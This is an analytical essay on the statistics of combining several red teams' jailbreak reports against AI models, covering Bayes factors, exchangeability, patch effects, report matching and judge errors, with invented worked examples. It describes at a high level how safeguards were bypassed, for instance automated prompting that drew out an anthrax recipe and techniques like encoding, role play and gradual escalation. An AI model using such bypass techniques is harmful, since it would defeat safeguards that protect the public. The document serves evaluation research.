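# Bayes factors for independence and dependence between red teams' jailbreak findings

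## What red teams report and why independence matters

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model on purpose to find ways it fails. A red team is a group that does this, and its members may work for the company that built the model, a government or an outside contractor. Several red teams often attack the same model. Their reports can be added together as separate evidence of the model's weaknesses only if their results are independent, which roughly means that knowing what one team found does not help in guessing what another found. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed results are under one hypothesis (here, that the teams' results depend on each other) than under another (that they are independent).

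The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red team at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make an anthrax weapon. The chatbot declined, so they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such results to the companies, which try to fix the problem. This is good for safety, but it complicates the statistics because a team that arrives after the fix is attacking a slightly different target.

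These experts found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The safeguards may be refusals the developer trained into the model, or separate AI systems, called classifiers, that monitor the conversation and block it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones get past the safeguards without reaching anything very harmful, narrow ones unblock one specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. So a team can truthfully report "no universal jailbreak" even if it has found several narrow ones.

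From here on, a finding means one reported and confirmed jailbreak. Confirmation can greatly change the count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) describes 11 candidate breaks reported by the contractor Trajectory Labs. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in all 11 the model had only answered requests that company policy allows. In four of them the testers did get a working exploit, but a second, weaker model supplied critical steps. Whether those are four findings or none depends on the counting rule, which has to be set before counting.

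Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use "judge" for the person, text-matching program or other AI model that decides whether an attack worked. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates (the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successes) often fail because the rates come from different kinds of attack or from judges that make different kinds of errors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of red teaming. Two teams with different judges can look independent, or dependent, purely because of how the judges scored the same responses.

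### Shared test sets and free search

Data on several red teams come mainly from shared test sets and free search. In a shared test set, every team tries the same listed attacks, and someone records every result, including failures. In free search, each team chooses where to look and reports only its successes.

In one exercise in the Fable 5.1 card, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on a fixed list of 200 queries, 100 of them harmful and 100 "dual-use" (useful to attackers and defenders alike). The attacker got useful information on two dual-use queries and failed on the other 198 queries on the list. If a second team tried the same 200 queries, an analyst could use the recorded failures as well as the successes to compare the teams query by query, and see where both succeeded, where only one did and where neither did.

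Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, describes testing by the AI Security Institute. The institute's testers were free to choose their approach. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking, and about two days later they had extended it to some longer tasks in which the model acts step by step with software tools. The report is useful, but it covers only the successes and the time they took, with no count of the approaches that failed.

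Many real exercises fall somewhere in between. Trajectory Labs and another contractor, 10a Labs, tested Fable 5.1 on the same tasks, but each team wrote its own attacks. One sent over 6,500 requests and the other over 6,700 prompts. Totals like these cannot show whether the two teams tended to fail on the same tasks.

### An invented example: two teams, 100 attacks

Suppose two red teams, A and B, each try the same 100 attacks on the same model, and each succeeds on 20. This is the report's running example, and all its numbers are invented.

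In an invented example, teams A and B each succeed on 20 of the same 100 attacks. If their results are independent, B's success rate is 20% whether or not A succeeded. B should then succeed on about 4 of A's 20 successes, but the teams share 12.

| Invented counts (expected under independence) | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 12 (4) | 8 (16) | 20 |
| A fails | 8 (16) | 72 (64) | 80 |
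| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The independence in this table is marginal independence. If we know only each team's overall success rate, one team's result on an attack doesn't help predict the other's. The table also omits which attack produced each result. This loses no relevant information if the attacks are exchangeable, meaning that the joint probability of the results stays the same when we shuffle the attack labels.

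Now suppose the same two invented teams had instead searched freely and each reported 20 findings, 12 of them shared. There would be no count of the 72 attacks that failed for both teams, and so no known total of 100. Without that total, we couldn't calculate that independent teams would be expected to share 4 findings. If only about 33 jailbreaks existed, independent teams with 20 findings each would be expected to share 20 × 20 / 33, or about 12, as these teams did. The same counts that suggest marked dependence in the first design could therefore be consistent with independence in the second.

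### What readers want to conclude

People care about independence because of two inferences they would like to draw from several reports.

One is that when teams keep finding the same things, there cannot be much left to find. In the free-search version of the invented example, Team A's list contains 12 of Team B's 20 findings, or 60%. If B's findings are as good as a random draw from everything that works on the model, then A has found about 60% of everything, so the total is about 33. The teams hold 28 distinct jailbreaks between them (12 + 8 + 8), which leaves about 5 that nobody has found. But if both teams had started from the same public collection of prompts, they would agree heavily however many other jailbreaks existed. The 60% would then be A's share of the jailbreaks in the places where both teams habitually look, and the number left could be 5 or 500.

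The other inference is from clean reports, in which a team doesn't find the kind of break it was looking for. If one competent team fails to break a model, that is some evidence of safety, and if five fail, it seems like much more. Readers met this argument in June 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5. The company wrote that over 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for breaks) had produced no universal jailbreak. It added that outside red-teaming organisations had not found one on long tasks either, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Quartz (2026) combined the testing into a single total of thousands of hours by the US government, the British institute and third parties, and reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, but left out the institute's partial progress.

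Anthropic is fairly open in the system card about how separate the red teams' tests were. It pointed its contractors towards a set of example tasks, and they mostly tested a variant of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with very similar safeguards. The public part of the bounty, which had roughly 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks, also ran on Opus 4.8. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours using established techniques on one ransomware task, and an unnamed partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public. There was some variety, as Trajectory Labs built its own tooling and spent days adapting an attack. None of this proves that the teams' results were dependent, but it does give reasons to doubt that their hours can be added together as if the tests were independent.

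Fable 5 came out on June 9. By June 12 the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the episode didn't contradict the claim that no team had found a universal jailbreak. It is suggestive, but it can't show that the earlier teams shared a blind spot, because they were mainly looking for more serious bypasses. Still, it showed within a week of release that the clean reports didn't mean there was nothing left to find. The base rate also gave reason to expect further bypasses. In December 2025 the UK government, summarising two years of the institute's tests, reported that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

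### Bayes' rule in odds form

In this report, a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person expects a claim to be true, given what they know. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1/4 is the same as odds of 1/3, or "1 to 3". The odds someone assigns before seeing the data are the prior odds, and the odds they assign afterwards are the posterior odds.

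The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true. In the invented example, with 100 attacks and each team's total held at 20 successes, independence gives a probability of about 24% for exactly 4 shared successes and about 7 in a million for exactly 12. A small likelihood is not enough to reject independence, because any particular outcome of a complicated exercise may be improbable under every hypothesis. The Bayes factor therefore compares the two hypotheses by dividing the likelihood under dependence by the likelihood under independence. Computing the likelihood under dependence requires an assumption about how strong the dependence might be, and the formula for the Bayes factor includes that assumption. The usual symbol is BF10, and values above 1 favour dependence.

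Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 1/4 that two teams' results are dependent, and the Bayes factor for dependence is 6 (chosen for easy arithmetic, not the value for the 100 attacks). The posterior odds are 1/3 × 6 = 2, so the posterior probability of dependence is 2/3. A colleague who knew that both teams had bought prompts from the same supplier might start at odds of 3 to 1 and would finish at 18 to 1. The two can agree on the Bayes factor even though their prior odds differ.

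Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same rule to the odds that a model carries elevated rather than acceptable risk. In one of her examples, a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a risky model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign comes back clean, the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.9, so the odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of 9. A second clean campaign of the same quality brings the total to 9 × 9 = 81, but only if it is independent of the first given the model's true risk. If the second team repeats the first team's moves, it will fail wherever the first team failed, whether the model is risky or acceptable, and the total stays at 9.

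Kaur defines an independent replication as a fresh run of the procedure, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Under this definition, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the previous reply, has run only one trial. This sensibly avoids counting each prompt as a separate trial, and it applies directly to figures like the bounty's 100,000 attempts. But the definition may be too weak for comparing organisations, because two companies with different operators and no shared files may still have staff who have read the same papers and expect the same weaknesses.

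### Association, its cause and its cost

The word "dependent" conflates three questions that need different evidence: whether the teams' results are associated, why they are associated, and how much the association reduces the reports' value.

A table of joint results is evidence about whether the red teams' findings are associated, and a Bayes factor is a good tool for assessing that evidence. In the invented example, the teams share 12 successes, compared with the 4 expected under independence, which is plainly relevant to whether there is an association.

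The table is much less useful for identifying the cause of the overlap. Perhaps both teams used the same library of prompts or the same consultant. Or perhaps they had no contact, and a couple of dozen of the 100 attacks are so easy that any competent team would succeed on most of them. Either explanation could account for 12 shared successes. The difference matters because teams with a common library may miss the same things for reasons that would not apply to a third team, while easy attacks are easy for everyone. Distinguishing the explanations requires information that is not in the table, such as how hard each attack is or where each team got its methods.

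How much an association between two teams' findings reduces the value of having both teams depends on its strength. A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour dependence over independence, but is easily misread as measuring how strong the dependence is. With 100,000 attacks on the list, even a faint association could yield an enormous Bayes factor, though the two teams together would be nearly as useful as two independent ones. With 10 attacks, two teams could find almost the same jailbreaks and the Bayes factor might barely move from 1.

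## Exchangeability and the idea of a shared failure population

One argument for adding several teams' reports together is that all the teams are sampling the same failure population, the set of all distinct jailbreaks that work on one fixed model and safeguard setup, whether or not anyone has found them. This argument needs the reports to be exchangeable, which is a weaker property than independence. Although each team draws its own sample from the set, nobody knows what the set contains, so we shouldn't treat the reports as independent.

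Results are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same when we shuffle their order or labels. For three attempts with one success, this means the success is equally likely to come first, second or third. Exchangeable results can still be dependent, so the result of one attempt can change the probability we assign to success on the next.

### Two urns

*Exchangeability and deFinetti's Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Colorado, describes drawing all the balls without replacement from an urn with one red ball and two white ones. The red ball comes first with probability 1/3, second with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and third with probability 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3. The three possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. They are also dependent, because drawing red first rules out drawing it later.

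Putting each ball back removes that dependence, but a different kind appears if we don't know what is in the urn. Suppose it is either 10% red or 50% red, and we think the two are equally likely. The first draw is red with probability 30%. Two reds in a row have probability (0.1² + 0.5²) / 2 = 13%, so after one red the probability of another is 0.13 / 0.30, or about 43%. The probability rises only because the first red makes us more confident that we have the 50% urn. If we knew the composition, the draws would be independent.

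Drawing a red ball makes further reds less likely in the first urn and more likely in the second. Free search shares features with both. A team reports each distinct jailbreak once, so its own findings resemble draws without replacement. Two teams can find the same jailbreak, so between teams it is as if the balls were returned to the urn.

### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for yes-or-no results, every exchangeable sequence that could go on forever behaves like draws from an urn of unknown composition. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state it this way: an infinite yes-or-no sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of independent sequences, each with a constant success rate. For any n results with s successes among them,

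P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(θ)

where θ is the success rate, running from 0 to 1, and F is a probability distribution over that rate, which acts as the prior. We can produce such a sequence by picking θ from F and then letting each attempt succeed with probability θ, independently of the others. The number of successes enters the formula and their order doesn't.

The rate need not have been picked at random. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, point out that the urn's composition is fixed but unknown. In their account, exchangeability describes how a person uses information and need not describe the mechanism that produced the data.

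The Pólya urn, another example in the Colorado notes, shows how much the two can differ. The urn starts with one red ball and one white, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour, so every draw physically changes the next one. Yet red-then-white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, white-then-red has the same, and longer sequences are exchangeable too. The probabilities match those of an untouched urn whose proportion of red is unknown, with every proportion equally likely beforehand. A single run of successes and failures may therefore fit equally well with a red team that builds on its successes and with one that has a fixed success rate we are gradually learning.

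The theorem holds only approximately for real exercises because they are finite. Gavalakis and colleagues give a counterexample due to the statistician Persi Diaconis, in which exactly one of two attempts succeeds and either order is equally likely. The results are exchangeable, but no prior on the success rate can produce them, because ruling out two successes requires a rate that is certain to be 0 and ruling out two failures requires one that is certain to be 1. More generally, the covariance between two results in de Finetti's mixture equals the variance of the unknown rate, so it can't be negative, whereas draws without replacement are negatively correlated.

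*Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) gives a bound on the error of this approximation. If k yes-or-no results are the start of an exchangeable sequence of length n, some mixture gives the probability of every event to within 2k/n. For 100 attacks from a list that could have run to 10,000, the error is at most 2 percentage points. If the 100 attacks are all there are, k equals n and the bound is useless, although the actual error may still be small. With exactly 20 working attacks among 100, one success lowers the chance of the next only from 20% to 19/99, or about 19.2%. Still, applying the theorem to a test set assumes that the attacks are a small part of a much longer list of similar ones, and whether that is true depends on how somebody wrote the list.

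### Independence given the population

"Independent samples of a shared failure population" can therefore only mean independent *given that population*. While the population is unknown, one team's findings should change what we expect another team to find. Fortini and Petrone observe that if we assumed outright independence, earlier results would never change our prediction for the next one, so we could learn nothing from them. An analyst who assumed this would have to ignore Team A's report when predicting Team B's.

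In an invented example, two teams, A and B, each try the same 100 attacks. An analyst thinks the teams share one success rate and starts by treating every rate as equally probable. Before seeing any results, she gives B a 50% chance of succeeding on a given attack. Then A succeeds on 20 of the 100. A Pólya urn that began with one ball of each colour, with red for success, would now hold 21 red balls out of 102. Her probability for B therefore drops to 21/102, or about 21%, even though the teams never had any contact.

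The Bayes factor for the invented table concerns a different sort of dependence, namely whether the teams succeed on the *same* attacks. Marginal independence takes each team's overall success rate as given, so it already accounts for the learning described in the last paragraph. In the invented table, the teams succeed on the same attacks far more often than marginal independence predicts.

Even this doesn't rule out independence given the population. Suppose that about 33 of the 100 invented attacks can work on this model, and that each team independently gets a workable attack to succeed 60% of the time (a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next). Each team's expected number of successes is then 33.3 × 0.6 = 20, of which 33.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 12 are shared with the other team and 8 are not. Both teams are expected to fail on 72 attacks, made up of about 5 workable ones and the 67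 that never work. These counts match the invented table.

So the two invented teams could be independent given the failure population and still produce that overlap. An analyst who knew which attacks were duds would set them aside and correctly find no association among the rest, since B succeeds on 60% of the workable attacks whether or not A did. An analyst who didn't know would correctly find a strong association across all the attacks. Whether an attack can work at all is the crudest measure of its difficulty, and finer differences in difficulty can produce the same pattern.

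Calling the population "shared" also assumes that the teams attacked the same model under the same threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals an attacker might have and how often, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. Two teams with different threat models are therefore estimating different quantities, even if both call the result a success rate.

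Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is). The average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual prompts became much more varied. Two teams using different temperatures could therefore report the same rate while facing rather different weaknesses.

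### Shuffling attacks, findings and teams

The shared test set can be written as a grid with a row for each of the 100 attacks and a column for each team. The attacks are exchangeable if shuffling whole rows, which keeps both teams' results for each attack together, doesn't change the grid's probability. We can then reduce the grid to four counts. The teams are exchangeable if swapping the columns doesn't change the probability either, so it doesn't matter which team we call A. Free search has no common grid, so the assumption applies to each team's own list. A team's findings are exchangeable if the order in which it made them is uninformative.

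These assumptions can fail separately. The attacks might be a randomly ordered sample even though one team is far more skilled than the other. Or two equally skilled teams might each have a list in which every finding led to the next.

De Finetti described an intermediate case, now called partial exchangeability, for groups that are related but different. Results are exchangeable within each group but not across groups. His example, as Fortini and Petrone recount, was tossing two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, we might treat all the tosses as one exchangeable sequence. If they are completely different, we might learn nothing about one from the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of the first coin should still affect what we expect of the second, but less than the second coin's own tosses do. Red teams are usually like the coins that look almost alike. The groups can also be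 types of team, such as outside contractors and government testers, if we would treat teams of the same type as interchangeable but not teams of different types.

Analysts usually put this into practice with a hierarchical model, in which each team has its own success rate and all the rates come from a common distribution. The more alike the teams are, the more each team's estimate depends on the others' results. Suppose a third invented team, C, succeeds on 3 of only 5 attempts, an observed rate of 60%. If experience with other teams suggests rates around 20%, and we give that experience the weight of 20 attempts, our estimate for C becomes (4 + 3) / (20 + 5) = 28%. If teams vary so widely that the experience deserves the weight of only 2 attempts, the estimate becomes (0.4 + 3) / (2 + 5), or about 49%.

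The drawback of treating results on a shared test set as partially exchangeable by team is that the analyst assumes marginal independence before looking at the overlap. Under partial exchangeability, shuffling A's column while leaving B's alone doesn't change the probabilities, so which attacks A succeeded on has no bearing on which ones B succeeded on. Given 20 successes each, B's successes are like 20 draws without replacement from an urn of 100 balls, where the 20 red balls are the attacks A succeeded on. The earlier probabilities of exactly 4 and exactly 12 shared successes come from this model.

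Rebaudo, Lin and Müller (2021) make a general version of this criticism in *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, arguing that partial exchangeability discards information about the design when the same units appear in every column. They prefer separate exchangeability, which allows us to shuffle the rows and the columns but keeps each row together. Two results on the same attack can then be more closely correlated than two results on different attacks. Separate exchangeability is therefore the better starting point for a shared test set, because it allows both hypotheses that the Bayes factor compares.

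A version of de Finetti's theorem applies to separately exchangeable grids that could be extended indefinitely. In such a grid, each result depends on an overall factor, a factor for its row, a factor for its column and its own noise. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a model of this form for safety tests, with one number for each AI model's ability and one for each test item's difficulty. An analyst of red teams could use the same structure, with teams in place of models and attacks in place of items.

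### When the assumptions fail

In a blog post, *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, Gelman (2022) explains that groups can be exchangeable without being identical. He recalls the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objecting in 1972 that schools can't be exchangeable because records show that they differ widely. Gelman replies that if we have information that distinguishes the groups, we can usually put it into the model as a covariate, a recorded characteristic such as a school's past results. One commenter adds that exchangeability is partly a choice about which information to use. If we know only that two red teams exist, we have no reason to treat them differently, but learning that A had six months and B had a weekend gives us one.

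Differences in skill are the easiest failure of exchangeability to repair, because a hierarchical model gives each team its own rate. The model can also include budget as a covariate. Fortini and Petrone describe hospitals that give different doses of a treatment, where we'd expect hospitals with similar doses to have similar results. Hours of testing could be treated like the dose. I'd trust this repair less with only two teams, because two success rates are very little evidence of how much teams vary, so the answer depends heavily on the prior.

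Using a single number for skill or budget also assumes that a weaker team finds every failure less often, when it may have no chance of finding some. The AI Security Institute, for example, took days to extend its jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to longer tasks. A team with one afternoon samples only the part of the failure population that can be found in an afternoon. If no team had more time than that, adding a covariate cannot account for the failures that take longer to find.

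Adaptive search is harder to deal with, because a team's earlier results determine what it tries later. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red team that works this way. One AI model writes a test, the target responds, and another model judges the response. The system keeps an average risk score for each category of weakness and spends more of its later rounds on categories that have produced failures. For every target where the comparison was possible, it found failures at a higher rate than replaying fixed prompts did. The researchers warn that these rates don't estimate how common failures are in deployment, because the search concentrates on categories that produce them.

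Exchangeable attempts all have the same chance of success beforehand, whereas an adaptive team's chances should improve as it learns. An analyst can check for learning if the team kept a log. Suppose that, in the invented example, 2 of team A's 20 successes came in its first 50 attempts and 18 in its last 50. If the attempts were exchangeable, the first half would contain 2 or fewer successes only about 4 times in 100,000. Unless the harder attacks came first, the team was probably learning.

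Recording the category of each attempt partly fixes this, because attempts within a category may be close to exchangeable. But another commenter on Gelman's post points out that a model can only include structure that somebody thought of. An analyst who assumes exchangeability must make the same prediction after 12 scattered successes as after 12 in a row. Updating within the model can't change this, so she has to be willing to drop the model.

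Choosing a larger unit can also help. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, notes that butterflies of the same species cluster together, so independence is more plausible between days of collecting than between individual butterflies. For red teams, the corresponding unit may be a whole campaign.

If team B has read team A's report, their findings aren't independent even given the population, because B is more likely to find a jailbreak that A has already described. A hierarchical model with a separate rate for each team doesn't account for this, and if the model also includes attack difficulty, the copied attacks may look easy. A covariate for whether B had read about each attack can help if B saw only some of A's findings, because we can then compare B's success on the ones it saw with its success on the ones it didn't. If B read about all of A's successes, the attacks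 that worked for A are the same ones B had read about, so the results alone can't separate the effect of reading about an attack from other reasons both teams might succeed with it.

A patch between tests changes the population. In the free-search version of the invented example, suppose there are 33 working jailbreaks, A reports 20 of them, and the company fixes exactly those 20 before B starts. B can then find at most the other 13, so the two teams' lists won't overlap. An analyst who didn't know about the patch might take the lack of overlap as a sign that the population was very large.

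Here a standard hierarchical model can shift the estimate in the wrong direction. It would raise the number of findings expected from B because A found many, but the more A found and the company fixed, the less there is for B to find. *Nonparametric priors with full-range borrowing of information* (2023) discusses models that allow for this negative association between groups. Recording the model version helps if both teams tested both versions. If A tested only the old version and B only the new one, any difference between their results could come from the teams or from the patch, and someone would have to rerun A's attacks on the new version to find out.

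## Turning jailbreak reports into countable data

A jailbreak report usually starts as some prompts, the model's replies and a claim that something went wrong. Before it can be entered in a grid of attacks and teams, someone has to confirm it, identify which model the team attacked, decide whether another team has reported the same jailbreak, and score it. Each of these decisions can change the measured overlap between teams, sometimes by as much as real dependence would.

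### Confirming a report

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty that Anthropic ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The model is old now, but the paper accounts for every report. Participants submitted 113 reports through HackerOne, a bug bounty company. Reviewers marked 17 as not applicable. Anthropic then dropped 9 that attacked the wrong subject area and 2 that later resubmissions had replaced, which left 85. These exclusions removed about a quarter of the reports before anyone looked for patterns in the rest.

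One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that the system had kept sending text, up to 128 tokens (short pieces of words), after a classifier had flagged the answer. This was a weakness in the deployed system, though the classifier had flagged the answer correctly. Analysts need to decide beforehand whether the failure population covers the whole setup, including the software around the model. If it does, the report counts as a finding.

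Confirming a report also means running the attack again, and the result may differ. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) shows the same problem with ordinary software bugs, where only 186 of 248 distinct findings crashed the system in all four replays. A hypothetical jailbreak that works 60% of the time would pass a rule requiring four successes in four replays 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time, and a rule requiring at least one success 97% of the time. If two teams both report this jailbreak and each report must pass the strict rule separately, both survive less than 2% of the time, so a genuine match would nearly always be lost. It's safer to match the reports first and then confirm each distinct jailbreak once.

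A replay may fail because the write-up left something out, so a failure doesn't prove that the original report was wrong. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt published attacks from their papers. For six attacks with especially large shortfalls, the rebuilt versions' success rates averaged 16.2 percentage points below the published ones. A more careful second pass cut the average gap to 7.6 points.

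### What counts as the same target

To identify its target, a jailbreak report needs to record the model's version, safeguards and settings, because the settings can change an attack's success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% as they varied settings such as the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. The rate was 47% when they left out the system message, which gives the model its standing instructions.

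Two models trained the same way can still break on different jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using models of one billion parameters each. They started from 25 data recipes, which are ways of choosing and filtering the text for pretraining, the long first stage of training. For each recipe they took three pretraining runs that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then gave each resulting model the same safety post-training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, with two different seeds, for a total of 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

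Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. For every prompt, the researchers recorded how often the model didn't refuse. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation of per-prompt rates | Best attack template stays best | Reliable prompt stays reliable |
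|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 67% of pairs | 75.0% |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 27% of pairs | 60.9% |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 | – | 58.7% |

The comparison covered 91 attack templates, which are reusable wrappers for harmful requests. A prompt counted as "reliable" if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten.

Most of the drop in correlation comes with a new pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. Chang and colleagues found the same order in all 25 recipes. When they repeated one pretraining run with the same seed on their own hardware, the correlation among the original and the repeats was only 0.844, so the particular run seems to matter more than the seed. The data did matter for how often a model broke, accounting for 49% of the variation in the models' average rates, although the uncertainty is large (12%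 to 70%).

Suppose team A attacks one model and team B attacks another that was pretrained separately on the same data. Even if B copied A's reliable prompts word for word, about 39% of them would miss the nine-in-ten mark on B's model. An analyst who treated the two models as one target could wrongly attribute these misses to differences in how the teams search.

The models' size seriously limits this evidence, because one billion parameters is tiny compared with the models that companies hire red teams to attack. The gap between models that share a pretraining run and models that don't also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but those models are even smaller. All 150 models also came from one family. A new post-training seed changed only the order of the training examples, whereas a real safety update usually changes the examples themselves. The 0.984 figure is therefore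 probably too high for two successive releases built on the same pretraining run.

Until someone repeats the experiment on larger models, it seems sensible to treat a new pretraining run as a new target unless there is evidence that jailbreaks carry over. This would apply to the contractors' tests of a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5, if the two models came from different runs. Their results would then be most informative about jailbreaks that depend on the safeguards, which were very similar for both models.

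### Deciding whether two reports match

GCG, the attack in Beyer and colleagues' test, goes by 29 names across 376 papers. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* while building a taxonomy from 932 studies of attacks on language models. They used an AI model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks, then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 distinct attacks. They sorted these into 507 types, including 106 that they added themselves and that no paper in the collection mentioned. They then placed the types in a grid of 24 cells, each defined by the attacker's goal and the kind of defence the attack gets around. Two teams' reports could share few attack names and still fall in exactly the same cells.

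To see how this affects overlap, suppose teams A and B search freely and each files six confirmed reports. In the table, numbers distinguish prompts that use the same technique, so "encoding 1" is the same prompt for both teams.

| Underlying weakness (invented) | Team A's reports | Team B's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards miss disguised text | encoding 1, encoding 2, translation | encoding 1, misspelling |
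| Model accepts a made-up setting | role play 1, fictional story | role play 2, role play 3, false authority |
| Safeguards judge each message alone | gradual escalation 1 | gradual escalation 2 |

The overlap, measured as the number of shared findings divided by the number of distinct findings, depends on how we match these 12 reports:

| Matched by (invented) | A's findings | B's findings | Shared | Distinct in total | Overlap |
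|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | 6 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| Technique | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| Underlying weakness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The estimate of what remains to be found changes just as much. If the teams are independent, multiplying the lengths of their lists and dividing by the number of entries they share gives an estimated total of 36 prompts, about 8 techniques or 3 weaknesses. That leaves an estimated 25 prompts, about one technique and no weaknesses undiscovered.

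Real attack collections can be more extreme. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built jailbreaks by combining 67 basic techniques and counted more than 100 million possible variants. Two teams that each drew 1,000 of these at random would expect to share at most 1,000 × 1,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.01 variants, even though they used the same 67 techniques. Different variants can still expose the same weaknesses. For the two models that were easy to break, Timm and colleagues compared random combinations with ones that experts had put together. Across ten pairings of model and subject area, the success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93, so random and expert attacks did best on mostly the same pairings.

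Software that compares text tends to group reports finely. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collected 8,414 records of malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Removing exact copies left 7,562 distinct texts, and ignoring trivial formatting differences removed only another 23. Neither step would have removed a reworded copy. More sophisticated tools can group reports too finely or too broadly. When *GPTrace* (2025) compared programs for grouping software crashes, one split single bugs into many groups and two others lumped different bugs together.

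Matching by weakness is also difficult, because one attack may exploit several weaknesses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks through prompts, labels an attack's technique separately from the weakness it exploits, and gives each attack every label that fits. This is sensible in a survey, but in a count of findings, a report with two labels could match two other reports that don't match each other. Whoever is counting would then have to decide whether the three reports make one finding, two or three.

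People don't always agree on these decisions either. When two annotators classified 115 of the attacks in Iyer and colleagues' collection, they chose the same cell out of 24 for 86.1% of them. For the 507 types, their kappa was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Missed matches make teams look more independent than they are and inflate estimates from capture-recapture, which infers the size of a hidden population from the overlap of incomplete lists.

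The right level of matching depends on the purpose. A developer can reasonably count two attacks as one finding if a single fix would stop both, but someone studying whether teams copy each other's prompts would want to count them separately. The analyst should choose the level before seeing how much the teams' findings overlap.

The overlap also needs to be compared with what independent teams would produce at the same level. Suppose the 100 attacks in the running invented example fall under 10 weaknesses, with 10 attacks each, and two independent teams each have a 20% chance of success on every attack. On average, each team would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the weaknesses. The teams would share about 8 of the 10 without any dependence.

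Granularity also affects claims about coverage. Iyer and colleagues checked six public benchmarks and found that together they covered at most 6 of the 24 cells. None tested attacks meant to overload a service or run up its costs. But the covered cells contain about 80% of the 507 attack types, because researchers have mostly studied the kinds of attack that the benchmarks test. Two teams that rely on these benchmarks could therefore agree about most of the known types while neither tries anything in 18 of the cells.

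### Scoring errors that create agreement

A judge that makes the same mistakes for every team can make their findings overlap strongly even when their real successes are independent. In the invented example, suppose that on 11 of the 100 attacks the model gives a long, harmless answer that the judge always mistakes for a success. On the other 89, each team really succeeds 10% of the time, independently. Each team then appears to succeed on 11 + 8.9, or about 20 attacks. Both appear to succeed on 11 + 0.89, or about 12, and both fail on about 72. These counts match the table, but only about one of the 12 shared successes is real.

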